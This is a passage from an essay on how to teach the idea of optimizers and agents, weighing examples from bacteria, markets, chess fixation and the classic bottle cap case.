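Teachers could also take more examples from biology, economics and current AI. One of Filan's readers compared bacteria with bubbles in boiling water. Bubbles form, grow, move toward lower pressure, split, merge and disappear at the surface. A bacterium also grows, moves toward food, divides and dies. The reader thought that people see the bacterium, but not the bubble, as an agent because they don't understand how the bacterium works, and that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who view things as humanlike. Filan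 disagreed, saying he could completely understand an algorithm that learns which of several options gives the highest reward and still consider it an optimization algorithm.

Markets are a good case from economics. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, two imagined speakers argue about whether a market is an agent in the textbook sense, meaning that its choices fit a single consistent set of preferences. One says it isn't, and the other suggests that a market may have something like preferences about who gets which goods, rather than about the goods themselves.

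Ann has three pears and wants only apples, while Ben has three apples and wants only pears. They swap all their fruit. The total amount of fruit is unchanged, so the trade is an improvement only if it matters who has which fruit. If a thief then moves one of Ann's apples to Ben, trading won't restore it, because Ann has nothing that Ben wants. As before the theft, no trade would benefit both of them, but Ann now has one fewer apple. Whether the market has recovered therefore depends on which outcomes count as its target.

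Such cases require more knowledge than the bottle cap does. To compare bubbles with bacteria, a learner needs to know that many bacteria sense whether food is getting more or less plentiful as they swim, and change direction more often when it is getting scarcer. Experts may also use the words differently. Adlam and colleagues cite the biologist Michael Levin, who has argued that even memories can count as agents. Examples from current AI can also go out of date, because what is true of one model may not be true of its successor.

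New examples can also cause fixation. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which chess players practiced a familiar checkmate and then saw a position with two shorter solutions. Ten of the 12 players missed both. After practicing one of the shorter solutions, they found it when they saw the position again, but still missed the other. A teacher who replaces the thermostat with a language model may therefore give learners a different blind spot, and would do better to keep changing the examples.

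A third remedy is to retire puzzles that researchers have solved. One of Flint's readers suggested going further, by no longer asking what an optimizer is and asking instead whether a system could become dangerously good at something. This would avoid some fruitless arguments, but it would bring back many of the old questions about goals, because researchers would still have to work out what a system might be good at and whether it would keep pursuing that result in new conditions.

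Retiring just the bottle cap would be easier, since it no longer helps researchers choose among the leading definitions. But newcomers still define optimization by its results, and the cap is a quick way to show them the problem with that. They also need to know it to follow much of the discussion. Kuhn's exemplars are solved problems, so the bottle cap now fits his description better than the thermostat or evolution does. Teachers have good reason to keep it for a first lesson, even if researchers stop using it to test new definitions.
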